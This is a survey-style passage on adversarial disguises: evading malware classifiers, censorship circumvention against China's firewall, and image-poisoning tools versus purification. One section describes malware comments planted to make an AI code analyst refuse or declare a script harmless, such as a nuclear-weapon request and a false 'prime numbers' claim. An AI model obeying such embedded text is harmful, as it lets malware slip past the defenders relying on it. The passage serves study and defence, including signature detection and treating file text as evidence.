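Training on EvadeML's own disguises looks best for the early version, but the protection was narrow. Against MalGAN, an attack that adds features chosen by a neural network, most detectors trained this way caught nothing. Those trained with conserved features caught every file. (Tong and colleagues simulated MalGAN's changes and did not build the actual PDFs.)

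Results for Android apps are partly different. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) also found that training on simulated changes gave little or no protection against real ones, with a gap of up to 96% between training on simulated changes and training on real ones. But training on one real attack sometimes helped against others.

### When a disguise has a floor

Conserved features can set a floor under the detector's score. Take every version of a malicious file that still works, and find the lowest score among them:

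floor = min f(φ(z′)), over every working version z′.

If the floor is above the threshold, no disguise gets through, even if the attacker knows the detector completely.

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 0.5. It adds 4 points for a script that runs when a document opens, and subtracts at most 3 points for all the harmless features an attacker could add. A malicious PDF that needs the script can't score below 1, so the detector always flags it. If harmless features could subtract 5 points, the attacker could lower the score to −1 and evade detection. DREBIN had this weakness, and attackers evaded it by only adding code.

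The floor also applies to harmless files. An ordinary form that runs a script when it opens scores at least 1, so the detector flags it. In Tong and colleagues' data, 4% of harmless PDFs contained JavaScript, the usual scripting language, and 14% of malicious ones had none. A detector that checked only for JavaScript resisted EvadeML, but these errors would make it impractical. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that used all eight conserved features still missed 11% of ordinary malicious files.

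A floor also depends on whether the detector measures the necessary feature correctly. In one attack, the script sat at a structural path that the detectors didn't check. In another, the attackers wrote the names of the necessary objects in a notation that PDF readers could parse but a copy of PDFrate could not. A detector using only conserved features missed all of these files, even though they still contained everything the malware needed. A detector that used all its features and had trained with the conserved ones fixed still caught 98%.

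Complete encryption similarly removes the minimum evidence that static analysis could otherwise rely on. The malicious instructions are still in the file, but the detector can't measure them, and the unpacking routine it can measure may also appear in harmless software. The program still has to carry out its harmful actions when it runs, so a sandbox can restore that minimum evidence if the malware doesn't detect that it is in one.

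### Comments meant for AI analysts

Some security teams now ask a language model what suspicious code does. Attackers may be able to evade this check by putting a sentence in the file that the model treats as an instruction, because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together.

In August 2026, the security company ESET reported a script designed to install malware for UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help in making a nuclear weapon, which had no effect when the script ran. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. According to its report *GuardBreaker* (2026), the group wanted an AI model reading the script to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. Neither this report nor Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* names a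 product that the comment defeated, so they are evidence of what the attackers intended but not of whether it worked.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey for the security group Cisco Talos, provides some evidence about the wider class of techniques. It describes four malware families and 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can add a comment with almost no effort, but it would be a poor rate for one who had to get past the same model many times.

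In the earliest of these comments, the attacker told AI systems that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers, although the script contained no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Defenders can use that exact text as a signature. Attackers can reword the comment, but they can't encrypt it without also hiding it from the model. Searching for such language should cause few false positives, as with the invisible characters in spam.

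Fetterman recommends keeping the models and designing the systems around them to treat text inside a file only as evidence. Comments meant to provoke a refusal are even simpler to handle, since the scanner's owner can sandbox any file the model refuses to analyse.

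## Internet traffic disguised from censors

People whose government blocks websites often reach them through a proxy, a server abroad that passes data between the user and the site. Censors try to recognise and block these connections, so the makers of circumvention tools disguise them. Like malware, the traffic must still work when disguised, so it has to carry data quickly in both directions. The disguise also has to last, because millions of people may have installed a tool and can't easily get a new version.

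### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides what a connection carries, but a censor who controls the network can still see the addresses at both ends and the size, timing and direction of every packet (a small unit of data). Most encrypted connections also begin with an exchange the censor can read. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, starts with a handshake in which the two computers list the ciphers they support and agree on keys.

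In 2011 Iran's censors found a way to recognize Tor, a network that relays traffic through volunteers' servers. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) recounts that they noticed Tor used a different number from ordinary secure websites when agreeing on encryption keys, and blocked all Tor traffic for several weeks. Censors can also test a suspected server by connecting to it themselves. Also in 2011, China's censors could identify a new Tor bridge, an entry server that Tor doesn't list publicly, in less than ten minutes.

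Circumvention tools disguise their traffic in three main ways:

- They make it look like nothing known. Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4 encrypt every byte from the first packet onwards, so the censor has no readable handshake to recognise.
- They imitate a permitted service, such as a Skype call.
- They run inside a real service. The tool opens a genuine TLS connection or voice call, for example, and sends its data through that.

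### Why imitation is so hard

Houmansadr and colleagues examined three systems that imitated other services, and found that even a censor who controlled a single Wi-Fi access point could recognise all three. An imitator has to copy everything the censor can observe, because the censor needs to find only one difference. That includes any side connections the real service opens, how those connections affect one another, how the service reacts to errors and lost packets, and even the bugs of one particular version. For example, a fake web server doesn't match any real server if it reacts to one faulty request like Microsoft's software and to another like Apache's.

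SkypeMorph made traffic to a Tor bridge look like a Skype video call. It copied the sizes and timing of Skype's packets, but it lacked the second connection that Skype used to control each call. Its packets also lacked a header field that appeared in every genuine Skype packet of the main connection.

Adding a fake control connection would not have solved the problem. When Houmansadr and colleagues dropped a few packets from a genuine call, the control connection immediately became much busier. When they closed the control connection, the call ended. A fake connection that sends meaningless data shows neither reaction. Dropping a few packets only briefly lowers a real call's quality, so a censor can run the packet-dropping test on ordinary callers without causing much harm.

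StegoTorus could imitate a web server and hide its data in files such as PDFs. These PDFs lacked the table listing each object's location in the file, and a censor could check for the table without opening the file. The server was also easy to probe. It reported success when asked for a page that didn't exist, whereas a real server returns an error, and it didn't reply to six of the nine kinds of request that Houmansadr and colleagues tried.

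CensorSpoofer sent web pages disguised as an internet phone call, with a forged return address so that they seemed to come from an uninvolved computer. A censor could test the disguise by calling that computer. A genuine phone program responds even to a call for an unknown user, but CensorSpoofer's server never received the call, so better imitation wouldn't have let it answer. The server would have had to forge the addresses of computers that really ran phone programs, and Houmansadr and colleagues found none among 10,000 random addresses.

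Houmansadr and colleagues called imitating other services "fundamentally flawed" and warned that a poor imitation may put its users at more risk than none, because it is easier to recognise than plain Tor. Some methods of hiding messages provably match the statistics of their cover, but the imitation systems matched only the properties their designers had thought of. Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the real service instead, as FreeWave did by hiding data in the sound of genuine Skype calls. Kadianakis (2013), in *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a message to a Tor mailing list, drew a similar lesson and proposed carrying Tor traffic between a real browser and a real web server.

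The tests show what a censor could do with little effort, but not whether any censor had done it. Events in China a few years later suggest that a very poor imitation can work for some time.

### How China's firewall found random-looking traffic

Tools that encrypt everything don't imitate any particular service, so they avoid the problem of flawed imitation. For some time the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, identified these tools by picking out suspicious connections from the length and randomness of their first packet, then probing the servers. The tools' developers made their servers resist probes, and from September 2020 these servers mostly stayed reachable.

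On 6 November 2021, two days before a major Communist Party meeting, China's Great Firewall began to block fully encrypted connections within moments and without probing them. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out how it did this by sending test packets from China to their own servers in the United States. They first sent packets made of one byte repeated 100 times, and tried all 256 possible bytes. The firewall blocked 40 of them, each with exactly four ones among its eight bits. It did not block packets that repeated only 11111110 or only 00000001, but it did block a packet that alternated between the two, which averaged four ones per byte.

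Further tests showed that the firewall looked only at the first packet of data, and blocked the connection if

3.4 < (number of ones) / (number of bytes) < 4.6,

unless the packet met one of these exemptions:

- Its first six bytes are printable characters, such as letters, digits and punctuation.
- More than half of its bytes are printable.
- It contains more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It begins like TLS or like HTTP, the web's unencrypted protocol.

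The rule works because random data is very regular on average. In a packet of n random bytes, each of the 8n bits is a one with probability ½. The average number of ones per byte is therefore 4, with a standard deviation of

√(8n × ¼) / n = √(2/n).

For a random 200-byte packet, the standard deviation of the average number of ones per byte is 0.1, so the limits of 3.4 and 4.6 are six standard deviations from the mean. Only about two such packets in a billion would fall outside them. By contrast, the opening message of a TLS connection from the Chrome browser averaged 1.56 ones per byte, because it contains many zeros. Random packets rarely meet the other exemptions either. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable, so the chance that all of the first six bytes are printable is (95/256)⁶, or about 0.3%.

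Better encryption doesn't help hide the fact that traffic is disguised, because it only makes the data look more random. The secret keys protect only the contents, since the traffic looks equally random under any key.

### What the rule cost, and how users got around it

To estimate false positives, Wu and colleagues applied the rule to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, where they expected few people to use circumvention tools. The rule would have blocked about 0.6%. Many of these connections started with the same few bytes, so they probably belonged to ordinary but uncommon protocols.

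China's censors reduced this harm by using the rule sparingly. In a scan of 5.5 million addresses outside China, 98% were unaffected, and the affected ones belonged mainly to companies that rent out servers, where people often set up proxies. Even there, the firewall blocked only about 26% of the connections that broke the rule. Someone who connects five times still has a 78% chance (1 − 0.74⁵) of being blocked at least once. After a block, the firewall also dropped further connections from that user to the same port on the server for up to three minutes.

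In January 2022, Wu and colleagues advised developers to start the first packet with a few bytes that met one of the firewall's exemptions. Six printable characters were enough, or three bytes that looked like the start of TLS. The firewall didn't check what followed those three bytes, and it accepted TLS version numbers that nobody had defined. Three bytes of TLS followed by random data therefore got through, although it is a hopeless imitation by the standards of *The Parrot is Dead*. Some developers added the fix to their tools within a day.

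A second remedy, released in October 2022, changed the number of ones. A random packet of 100 bytes has about 400 ones. Adding 18 bytes of ones brings the total to 544 in 118 bytes, or 4.61 per byte, which is just above the limit. A block of ones at the end would be easy to spot, so the tool shuffles all the bits in an order that depends on a secret it shares with the server, which uses the same secret to put them back. The shuffling hides where the extra bits are, but the packet still has more ones than zeros and no other structure. A censor who studied the method could probably write a rule for that too, though the tool can vary its target number of ones.

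Both remedies reportedly still worked in China in February 2023. One provider said that a similar change had taken its service in Iran from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users.

In a later talk, Wu and colleagues reported that this form of blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, just after Xi Jinping's re-election as president, so the prefixes had faced this rule for only about fourteen months. It's unclear whether the blocking has resumed. In undated notes on the paper, the makers of Lantern, one of the affected tools, warn that any new Lantern protocol with a random first packet "gets blocked in CN within seconds", but they may be describing either the earlier system or a later one.

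### Recognising a handshake inside the tunnel

A tunnel that runs inside a real service avoids both the mistakes of imitating a protocol and the test that counts one bits, but it still carries ordinary browsing, which has its own patterns. When a user opens a secure website through a proxy, the browser performs a TLS handshake with the site through the tunnel. The tunnel encrypts the handshake messages again but usually changes their sizes only slightly.

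*Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for the TLS handshake between a browser and a website. The browser typically sends an opening message of 200 to 550 bytes, the website replies with a few thousand, and the browser answers with a short message. If this sequence appears after a connection is already encrypted, the connection is probably carrying someone's browsing to a proxy.

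The detector applies two tests, and flags a connection only if it passes both. The first compares the sizes and directions of three packets in a row with those in real handshakes. The second groups consecutive packets that travel in the same direction into bursts and computes how far the burst sizes s are from those of a typical handshake:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here μ is the list of average burst sizes, and C records how much each burst varies and how the bursts vary together. Suppose the browser's first message varies by about 50 bytes from one handshake to the next, and the website's reply by about 1,000. If both are 200 bytes larger than average, the first counts as a deviation of 4 and the second as 0.2.

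Xue and colleagues tested the detector for 30 days at an internet provider with over a million users, while visiting 1,000 popular websites through each of 23 proxy set-ups. The table shows some of the results.

| Disguise | Connections detected |
|---|---|
| Shadowsocks | 85% |
| VMess | 77% |
| VMess inside two further protocols | 69% |
| VMess, up to eight streams sharing a connection | 17% |
| XTLS-Vision, with heavy padding | 51% |
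| obfs4, with heavy padding | 44% |

The main detector wrongly flagged about 0.05% of the provider's ordinary connections. The last two tools add so much meaningless data, or padding, that packet sizes reveal little. Xue and colleagues therefore trained separate detectors on padded handshakes and relied more on the direction of packets, which caused more errors. The obfs4 detector applied only to connections whose protocol the monitoring software couldn't identify, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of them.

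Wrapping the traffic in more layers made little difference because the handshake was still inside. Sending several streams through one connection worked better, since packets from one stream interrupt the handshake in another. But this protects a connection only while several streams are active, and a censor needs to detect just one connection to block the server. If each connection had an independent 17% chance of detection, the censor would have a 98% chance of detecting at least one in 20. Combining streams does reduce the number of connections, which lowers the chance that the server is detected.

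For this test, Xue and colleagues made the browser use TLS 1.2. The TLS 1.3 handshake is shorter, so it is easier to confuse with other traffic, and a detector for it raised many more false alarms. When the browser could choose, 38% of its connections still used TLS 1.2. A censor could catch many users by looking only for those connections, but this method should become less useful as websites upgrade.

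Padding and combining streams can make packets larger and exchanges longer, but neither can make them smaller or shorter. A tunnel that needs an extra handshake therefore can't look like the many direct connections that need only one short exchange. Xue and colleagues suggest sending traffic on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the user is doing. The tool would then have to send dummy packets when the user has no traffic and delay packets when there is too much, which would slow it down.

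A proxy also affects timing. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) describes how to detect a proxy from the gap between two response times. The proxy acknowledges the browser's packets itself but has to forward requests to the website. If a round trip to the proxy takes 50 milliseconds and the onward round trip to the website takes another 100, the acknowledgement arrives after 50 milliseconds and the website's answer after 150. In a direct connection, the two times are usually much closer. Each obfs4 server can choose a random pattern of packet sizes and delays at installation, which works much like a key. According to the study's slides, this pattern made obfs4 slower and easier to detect, because it could add delays but couldn't remove the gap.

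### Disguises that arrive as a file

If censors eventually learn to recognise each disguise, developers can try to replace disguises faster. Software updates are slow for this purpose. The Tor Project's *Integrate new pluggable transport* points out that new versions of Tor Browser take effort to produce and that censors may block the downloads.

*Proteus* (2023) presents a system that keeps the disguise in a short specification file, separate from the program. The file describes the messages the two ends exchange and their format. When a censor blocks one protocol, users and proxies install a new file and keep the same software. A proxy can run several protocols at once, so users who still have an old file don't lose their connection. Proteus also limits what a malicious file can do to a user's computer. The paper described the system as work in progress, and a Tor Project page proposes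 discussing whether to add it to Tor Browser. WATER, a similar tool, delivers each disguise as a small program in WebAssembly, a format that runs on many kinds of device.

*Censorship Evasion with Unidentified Protocol Generation* (Wails, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes UPGen, which also automates the writing of disguises. It generates new encrypted protocols that look like harmless ones the censor doesn't know. Each proxy can use a different protocol, so a censor who identifies one doesn't automatically find the other proxies. This is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than most disguises are, because the generator can be public as long as the protocols it generates are varied enough.

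UPGen depends on the censor allowing unknown protocols. A censor who blocked everything unfamiliar would stop every UPGen protocol, but would also disrupt many businesses and games. A new outer protocol also doesn't by itself remove the handshake or the timing gap inside the tunnel, so a replaceable disguise needs some way to change those too.

### Making a block expensive

Houmansadr and colleagues note that imitating an unpopular protocol is futile because the censor will block both the protocol and its imitation. But if a disguise is hard to separate from a service that the country's economy needs, the censor may not block it.

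*Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that disguises traffic by sending it through large numbers of temporary proxies using WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in browsers. Blocking the proxies one by one is difficult because they keep changing, and blocking WebRTC altogether would interrupt ordinary calls. But using a real protocol doesn't guarantee that the traffic looks ordinary. Xue and colleagues mention that researchers have identified Snowflake by unusual details in the way it sets up encryption.

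The protection therefore depends on how accurately the censor can separate proxied traffic from ordinary traffic and how much harm from wrongful blocking it will accept. Suppose one connection in 10,000 goes to a proxy, and a censor uses the handshake detector, which catches about 75% of proxied connections and wrongly flags 0.0544% of the rest. Out of 10 million connections, it would correctly flag 750 and wrongly flag about 5,400. Blocking them all makes sense only if the censor values stopping one proxied connection more than it minds the harm from wrongly blocking about seven others. For this reason, Xue and colleagues caution against calling the tools they tested broken.

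How much harm a censor will accept also changes with events, so a disguise that is normally too disruptive to block may fail when its users need it most. Iran has repeatedly blocked all encrypted traffic, and Egypt and Libya have at times disconnected from the internet entirely. China began blocking random-looking traffic just before one political event and stopped just after another. It also started blocking TLS-based tools on 5 October 2022, eleven days before a Party congress.

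### Why crude disguises last

The firewall's limited blocking suggests that its operators worry about false positives. Wu and colleagues see the sampling as further evidence that censors care more about avoiding false positives than about catching every proxy, though they think sampling may also save computing power.

False positives can't fully explain why the three-byte prefix worked for so long. A real TLS handshake has much more structure after its third byte, and the firewall could have checked some of it without blocking genuine TLS. It could also have skipped the first few bytes and counted the 1 bits in the rest. Either change would have needed more computing or engineering work, and the censors may have thought the existing rule was good enough. The firewall also ignored UDP, another way of sending packets, so users could evade the rule by switching to it.

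Outsiders know little about how censors make these choices. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (2016) named the lack of solid information about censors' technical capabilities and tolerance for errors as a chief obstacle to research. In a 2026 summary, Lantern describes leaked internal notes from MESA Lab, a Chinese research group that it links to the Great Firewall. The notes analyse Xue and colleagues' paper and list the method's weaknesses, including its poor results when streams share a connection and the lack of public code. They also include an estimate that the firewall would accept a false positive rate below 0.6%. Lantern attributes this estimate to the lab, but the Chinese text it quotes attributes it to Xue and colleagues, so it is not new evidence of the censors' tolerance.

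The notes show that people on the censor's side read the research closely, but not that anyone has deployed the detector. Lantern advises developers to combine streams and to use QUIC, a newer web protocol that runs over UDP, because the lab had noted that the paper didn't test QUIC. Developers who follow this advice are relying on a gap that the censor's side already knows about.

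## Photographs and artworks altered to mislead AI models

Several tools try to protect pictures by altering them slightly before their owners post them, so that a model trained on them learns something false. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) do this for faces, and Glaze and Nightshade (both 2023) do it for artworks. When censors learn to recognise a disguise, the makers of a circumvention tool can send their users a new one, but someone who has posted a photograph can't replace it in the same way, because other people may already have copied it.

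These tools poison training data rather than evade a finished classifier. But their users are still hiding something, and the adaptive adversary is whoever builds the model.

### A small change that moves a picture a long way

A face recogniser uses a neural network called a feature extractor to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures of the same person get similar lists. To name the person in a new photograph, the recogniser finds the stored picture with the most similar list.

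Fawkes and LowKey look for a change that people barely notice but that moves this list a long way. In outline, they look for the change δ that

maximises ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖, subject to v(x, x + δ) ≤ ε,

where x is the photograph, g is the feature extractor, v measures how visible the change is, and ε is the most visible change the owner will accept.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and ordinary photographs of Anna have lists near (0.2, 0.8). She alters every photograph she posts, which moves their lists to about (0.9, 0.1). A security camera later takes a picture of her with the list (0.25, 0.75). The lists of her altered photographs are about 0.92 away from this one, but the list of a photograph of Ben, (0.3, 0.6), is only about 0.16 away, so the recogniser identifies her as Ben.

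Anna doesn't know which feature extractor the model builder will use, so the tools compute the change on public extractors and rely on it also working on others.

Glaze and Nightshade move a picture's description towards a chosen target. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that Glaze picks a style from artists whose work is in the public domain. A style too close to the user's own gives little protection, and one too different makes the change visible. Glaze then makes a copy of the artwork in the chosen style and alters the original so that its description moves towards the copy's. An image generator trained on the altered works should learn the wrong style. This matters because a generator can learn to imitate an artist from only a few pictures.

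Nightshade does the same with subjects. It can alter a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the generator describes it as something closer to a cat. Many subjects appear in relatively few training pictures, so even a few dozen altered ones can noticeably distort what a generator draws when someone asks for a dog. The damage can also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf". According to the website of LightShed, a system for undoing such changes, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times.

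### The model builder moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool that alters photographs can protect people from face recognition for long. A user alters a picture once, and the change must fool every model that anyone later trains on it. The model builder can choose a training method after seeing the picture, and can try again with the same picture years later.

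Earlier tests did not reveal this because they covered only a single round, in which the user alters some pictures and the builder then trains a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a contest with many rounds, in which the builder keeps everything from earlier ones. If a new training method defeats last year's alterations, the builder can train only on last year's pictures and ignore anything newer. A better alteration tool doesn't help the user then, because faces change slowly, and a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still reliably recognise them at 30.

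For this reason, they don't expect an arms race like the one between spammers and filter owners. Once a model builder has collected a photograph, its owner can't change that copy. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera can still take part in an arms race, because they can study the recogniser first and change the disguise later.

### Training on the tool's output, or waiting

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two strategies for the model builder, using more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, all the pictures that the builder would collect of a different celebrity were altered, and the recogniser then had to name that person in unaltered pictures. The tools worked well against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, which got 55% to 77% of the protected celebrities' pictures wrong, compared with 8% for people without protection.

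The first strategy is to train the model on pictures altered by the protection tool. Fawkes and LowKey are public so that anyone can protect their pictures, and a model builder can therefore run them too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the tools to alter pictures of half the celebrities, then trained the feature extractor to give each person's altered and unaltered pictures similar lists of numbers. After that, the recogniser made no more errors on protected people than on anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training, where the attack adapts to the network as it learns, because the alterations never change.

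They also trained a network to detect altered pictures, using photographs of 25 people. In photographs of 20 other people, it found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. False positives do the builder little harm, since each one only means discarding a usable photograph, but mail providers and censors have to be much more careful to avoid them.

A tool could in principle add a secret random element for each user, like a key, so that what the builder learns from one person's pictures doesn't carry over to another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that existing tools don't do this successfully and that designing one that does is an open problem. Such a tool also wouldn't help against the second strategy, which is to wait for a better model without studying the tool.

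| Tool | Released | Models it fooled | Models it failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, which it was designed to fool | All the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, which it was designed to fool, and several older models | MagFace (March 2021), adapted CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard face recognisers, including MagFace | Adapted CLIP |

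A model that could defeat Fawkes 1.0 came out a month before it did. The evidence against LowKey is a little weaker, because it relies on a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted to faces themselves. They did so because they knew of no face recogniser built on CLIP.

Updating Fawkes didn't restore lost protection. About 500,000 people had downloaded the first version. The recogniser Celeb1M had an error rate of 100% when the new version had altered all of a user's pictures, but only 6% when the first version had altered half of them and the new version the rest. The recogniser could match new photographs to the half altered by the first version.

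An unaltered picture has the same effect. If one unaltered photograph of Anna is online at (0.2, 0.8), it is 0.07 from the security camera's picture, so the recogniser names her correctly however many altered ones she has posted. In the experiments, one unaltered picture was enough to break the protection. A model builder could also use only pictures posted before any of these tools existed, and most people already have some online.

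The more robust models were slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, which might have discouraged builders from using them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues kept the accuracy of the best model by running it first and using a robust one only when the first result was uncertain. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed both. The tests used tidy collections of celebrity photographs and protected only one person at a time, so the task might be harder in a real system, but a builder who fails can keep the pictures and try again.

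### Purification

A model builder can also try to remove the alteration before training, which researchers call purification. The most common method uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. Adding enough noise to a protected picture swamps the alteration. The model then removes the noise and fills in what is likely in an ordinary picture, which doesn't include the alteration. Randomised smoothing also relies on noise to swamp alterations.

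In 2024 Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr reported that simple processing of this kind defeated Glaze, Mist (another tool that protects artworks) and similar tools. Their best-known method adds noise and then runs the picture through a model that enlarges images. They concluded from a user study that artists who relied on these tools were still vulnerable to imitation. According to Martin and colleagues, the result depended on the artwork's style. Rough textures hid the alterations better, while flat colours made them easier to remove. In some cases people couldn't reliably tell the cleaned pictures from originals that had never been protected.

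The developers of Glaze repeated the attack and agreed that it removed much of version 1's protection and some of version 2.0's. They objected that it also removes detail from the artwork, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures, so the generator has less of the style to learn. They then released version 2.1, which they said gave stronger protection. But their first tests used their own version of the attack, and they later acknowledged that the original code produced better pictures. Designers of image classifiers had often made the same mistake of testing a defence against a weak version of an attack.

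### Learning what the alterations look like

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a network on the tools' own output, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with faces. Because the tools are public, the team could make as many altered pictures as they liked and teach the network to recognise the patterns the tools add. When LightShed finds such a pattern in a new picture, it estimates the pattern and subtracts it.

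It detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered ones. A single network could also recognise the alterations of several different tools. Martin and colleagues found that the alterations look faint but, unlike random noise, are regular and closely follow the shapes in the picture, which probably explains why they can be detected. Applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other made an altered picture easier to detect.

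How much detection matters depends on what the artist wants. A model builder who finds altered pictures may discard them. Discarding them defeats the purpose of Nightshade, which is to corrupt the generator, but it gives an artist who only wants to stay out of the training data what they wanted. With photographs of faces, the builder still has the unaltered ones, which are more useful for recognising the person.

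LightShed may be less reliable at removing protection than at detecting it. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, tested it on pictures of cats protected with Mist. They trained one image generator on the cleaned pictures and another on unprotected pictures, then asked 15 people to compare the output. People preferred the output of the generator trained on unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. But they saw no significant difference in quality when protected pictures that hadn't been cleaned were used in place of the cleaned ones, so it isn't clear how much protection there was to remove. The test also didn't cover Glaze or Nightshade.

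### General models as purifiers

Pleimling and colleagues mainly tested whether removing protection still requires a specialised system like LightShed. They used ordinary image-editing models, without adapting them for the task, against six kinds of protection, and weakened or removed all six. In a second comparison, six participants preferred pictures made after cleaning with OpenAI's GPT-4o to those made after cleaning with LightShed or Hönig and colleagues' method in at least 87% of pairs.

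One of their experiments compared the model builder's two strategies again. UnGANable is a tool that alters photographs of faces so that a deepfake generator can't reproduce the person accurately. After an editing model called SDXL cleaned the altered photographs, the generator's output matched the right person for 64% of them. Training SDXL on pictures from the public tool raised this to 70%. But a newer model, SD3, reached 78% with no such training, so waiting for a newer model worked better than studying the tool.

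LightShed's developers release their code only to researchers who ask for it. This can slow some people who would misuse the code, but it doesn't affect anyone who uses a general model instead.

### When the protector and the editor use different models

Protection tools compute their changes to a picture using a particular model, but the person who later edits the picture may use another. If a change doesn't transfer to another classifier, it only fails to fool that classifier. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that the consequences are worse with image editors, because an editor unaffected by the change redraws the picture without it. That person can then use any model on the new picture, including the one the tool was designed to mislead.

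Zhao and colleagues built a purifier on a different kind of network from the one the protections targeted. It had been trained only to remove ordinary random noise, without any protected pictures. In one test, they trained a generator to imitate three artists, then measured how often a classifier recognised the correct genre in its pictures. The figure was 99.7% when the generator was trained on unprotected artworks.

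| Protection | Protected artworks | After JPEG compression | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 99.7% |
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 99.7% |

The protections clearly work on a generator that trains on the pictures as they are, but ordinary file compression undid most of the effect, and purification undid nearly all of it. Recognising a genre is easier than recognising one artist's style, so these figures may overstate how good the imitations were. Zhao and colleagues didn't test Glaze or Nightshade.

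Switching to a different model doesn't always help the person editing a protected picture. Protections designed for version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, disturbed edits by version 2.0 almost as much. The purifier's advantage seems to come from a larger difference in design than the one between those versions. The purifier also worked when Zhao and colleagues recomputed three of the protections for an editor of its own general type, more than halving the measured difference between edits of protected and unprotected pictures.

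Purification is sometimes unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures directly to five widely used editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. They report that all five edited them about as well as unprotected pictures, and illustrate this with samples. Someone using one of these services could therefore remove the protection without knowing it was there.

### Protections aimed at the purifier

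A designer can try to make alterations that survive purification by including the purifier when computing them. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable on 17 pictures whose protection they had removed. The new alterations survived in only 17% of cases, and the search for better ones stopped improving after a few steps.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, explain why this is hard:

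- Many protections work by misleading the encoder, the part of an image generator that compresses a picture into a description. The purifiers they studied have no such part, and the network they do have is much harder to mislead.
- A purifier doesn't train on the protected picture, so the picture can't poison it.
- Purification keeps the broad structure of a picture fixed and redraws the fine detail, so an alteration can affect only the detail.

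A purifier's output is also partly random. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs for a single picture differed from each other far more than the altered picture differed from the original. Someone designing an alteration therefore can't expect a precise pattern to survive purification.

Their own method, AntiPure, doesn't try to preserve the pattern. It tries to make the purifier damage the picture, by looking for the change δ that

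maximises ‖P(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖, subject to no pixel changing by more than η,

where P(x + δ) is the purified picture. A generator trained on the damaged result will then learn the damage too. AntiPure concentrates on fine detail, which the purifier controls least, and tries to confuse the purifier about how much noise remains at each step.

Yang and colleagues report that AntiPure distorted a generator's output more than earlier protections did when someone purified the pictures first. They don't claim that it prevents imitation. They think an alteration can't make a purifier distort a picture's main structure, but can make imitation harder and the results easier to recognise as fakes. AntiPure also targets only one family of purifiers, and people who collect the pictures can use another. Its users therefore have the same timing problem as users of Fawkes, but have to predict future purifiers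 as well as future models.

### Does it raise the cost?

The developers of Glaze similarly accept that someone may eventually break any version, but reject the view that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compare Glaze to spam filters, firewalls and antivirus programs, which are useful even though none is secure forever. They argue that artists are losing work now, and that most understand they will have to update the tool and protect their pictures again.

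The comparison with spam filters is imperfect because an update to Glaze comes too late for works that have already been collected. The new version can protect an artist's new works and any uncollected old ones, whereas an updated spam filter checks every message that arrives afterwards, including copies of old spam.

The tools add little work for the person most likely to target a particular artist, and a large company could avoid most of the work they add. Zhao and colleagues' purifier took about four hours to train and one minute to clean a picture on a single graphics card. Once the purifier was trained, someone who wanted to imitate one artist and had 20 of her pictures could clean them in 20 minutes. Cleaning a company's billion pictures would take about 1,900 years on one card, or nearly two years on a thousand. But a company that could detect altered pictures as well as LightShed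 does would need to clean only those. If one picture in a thousand were altered, a hundred cards could clean them in a week. Compression takes almost no computing time, and it undid most of the protection in Zhao and colleagues' test.

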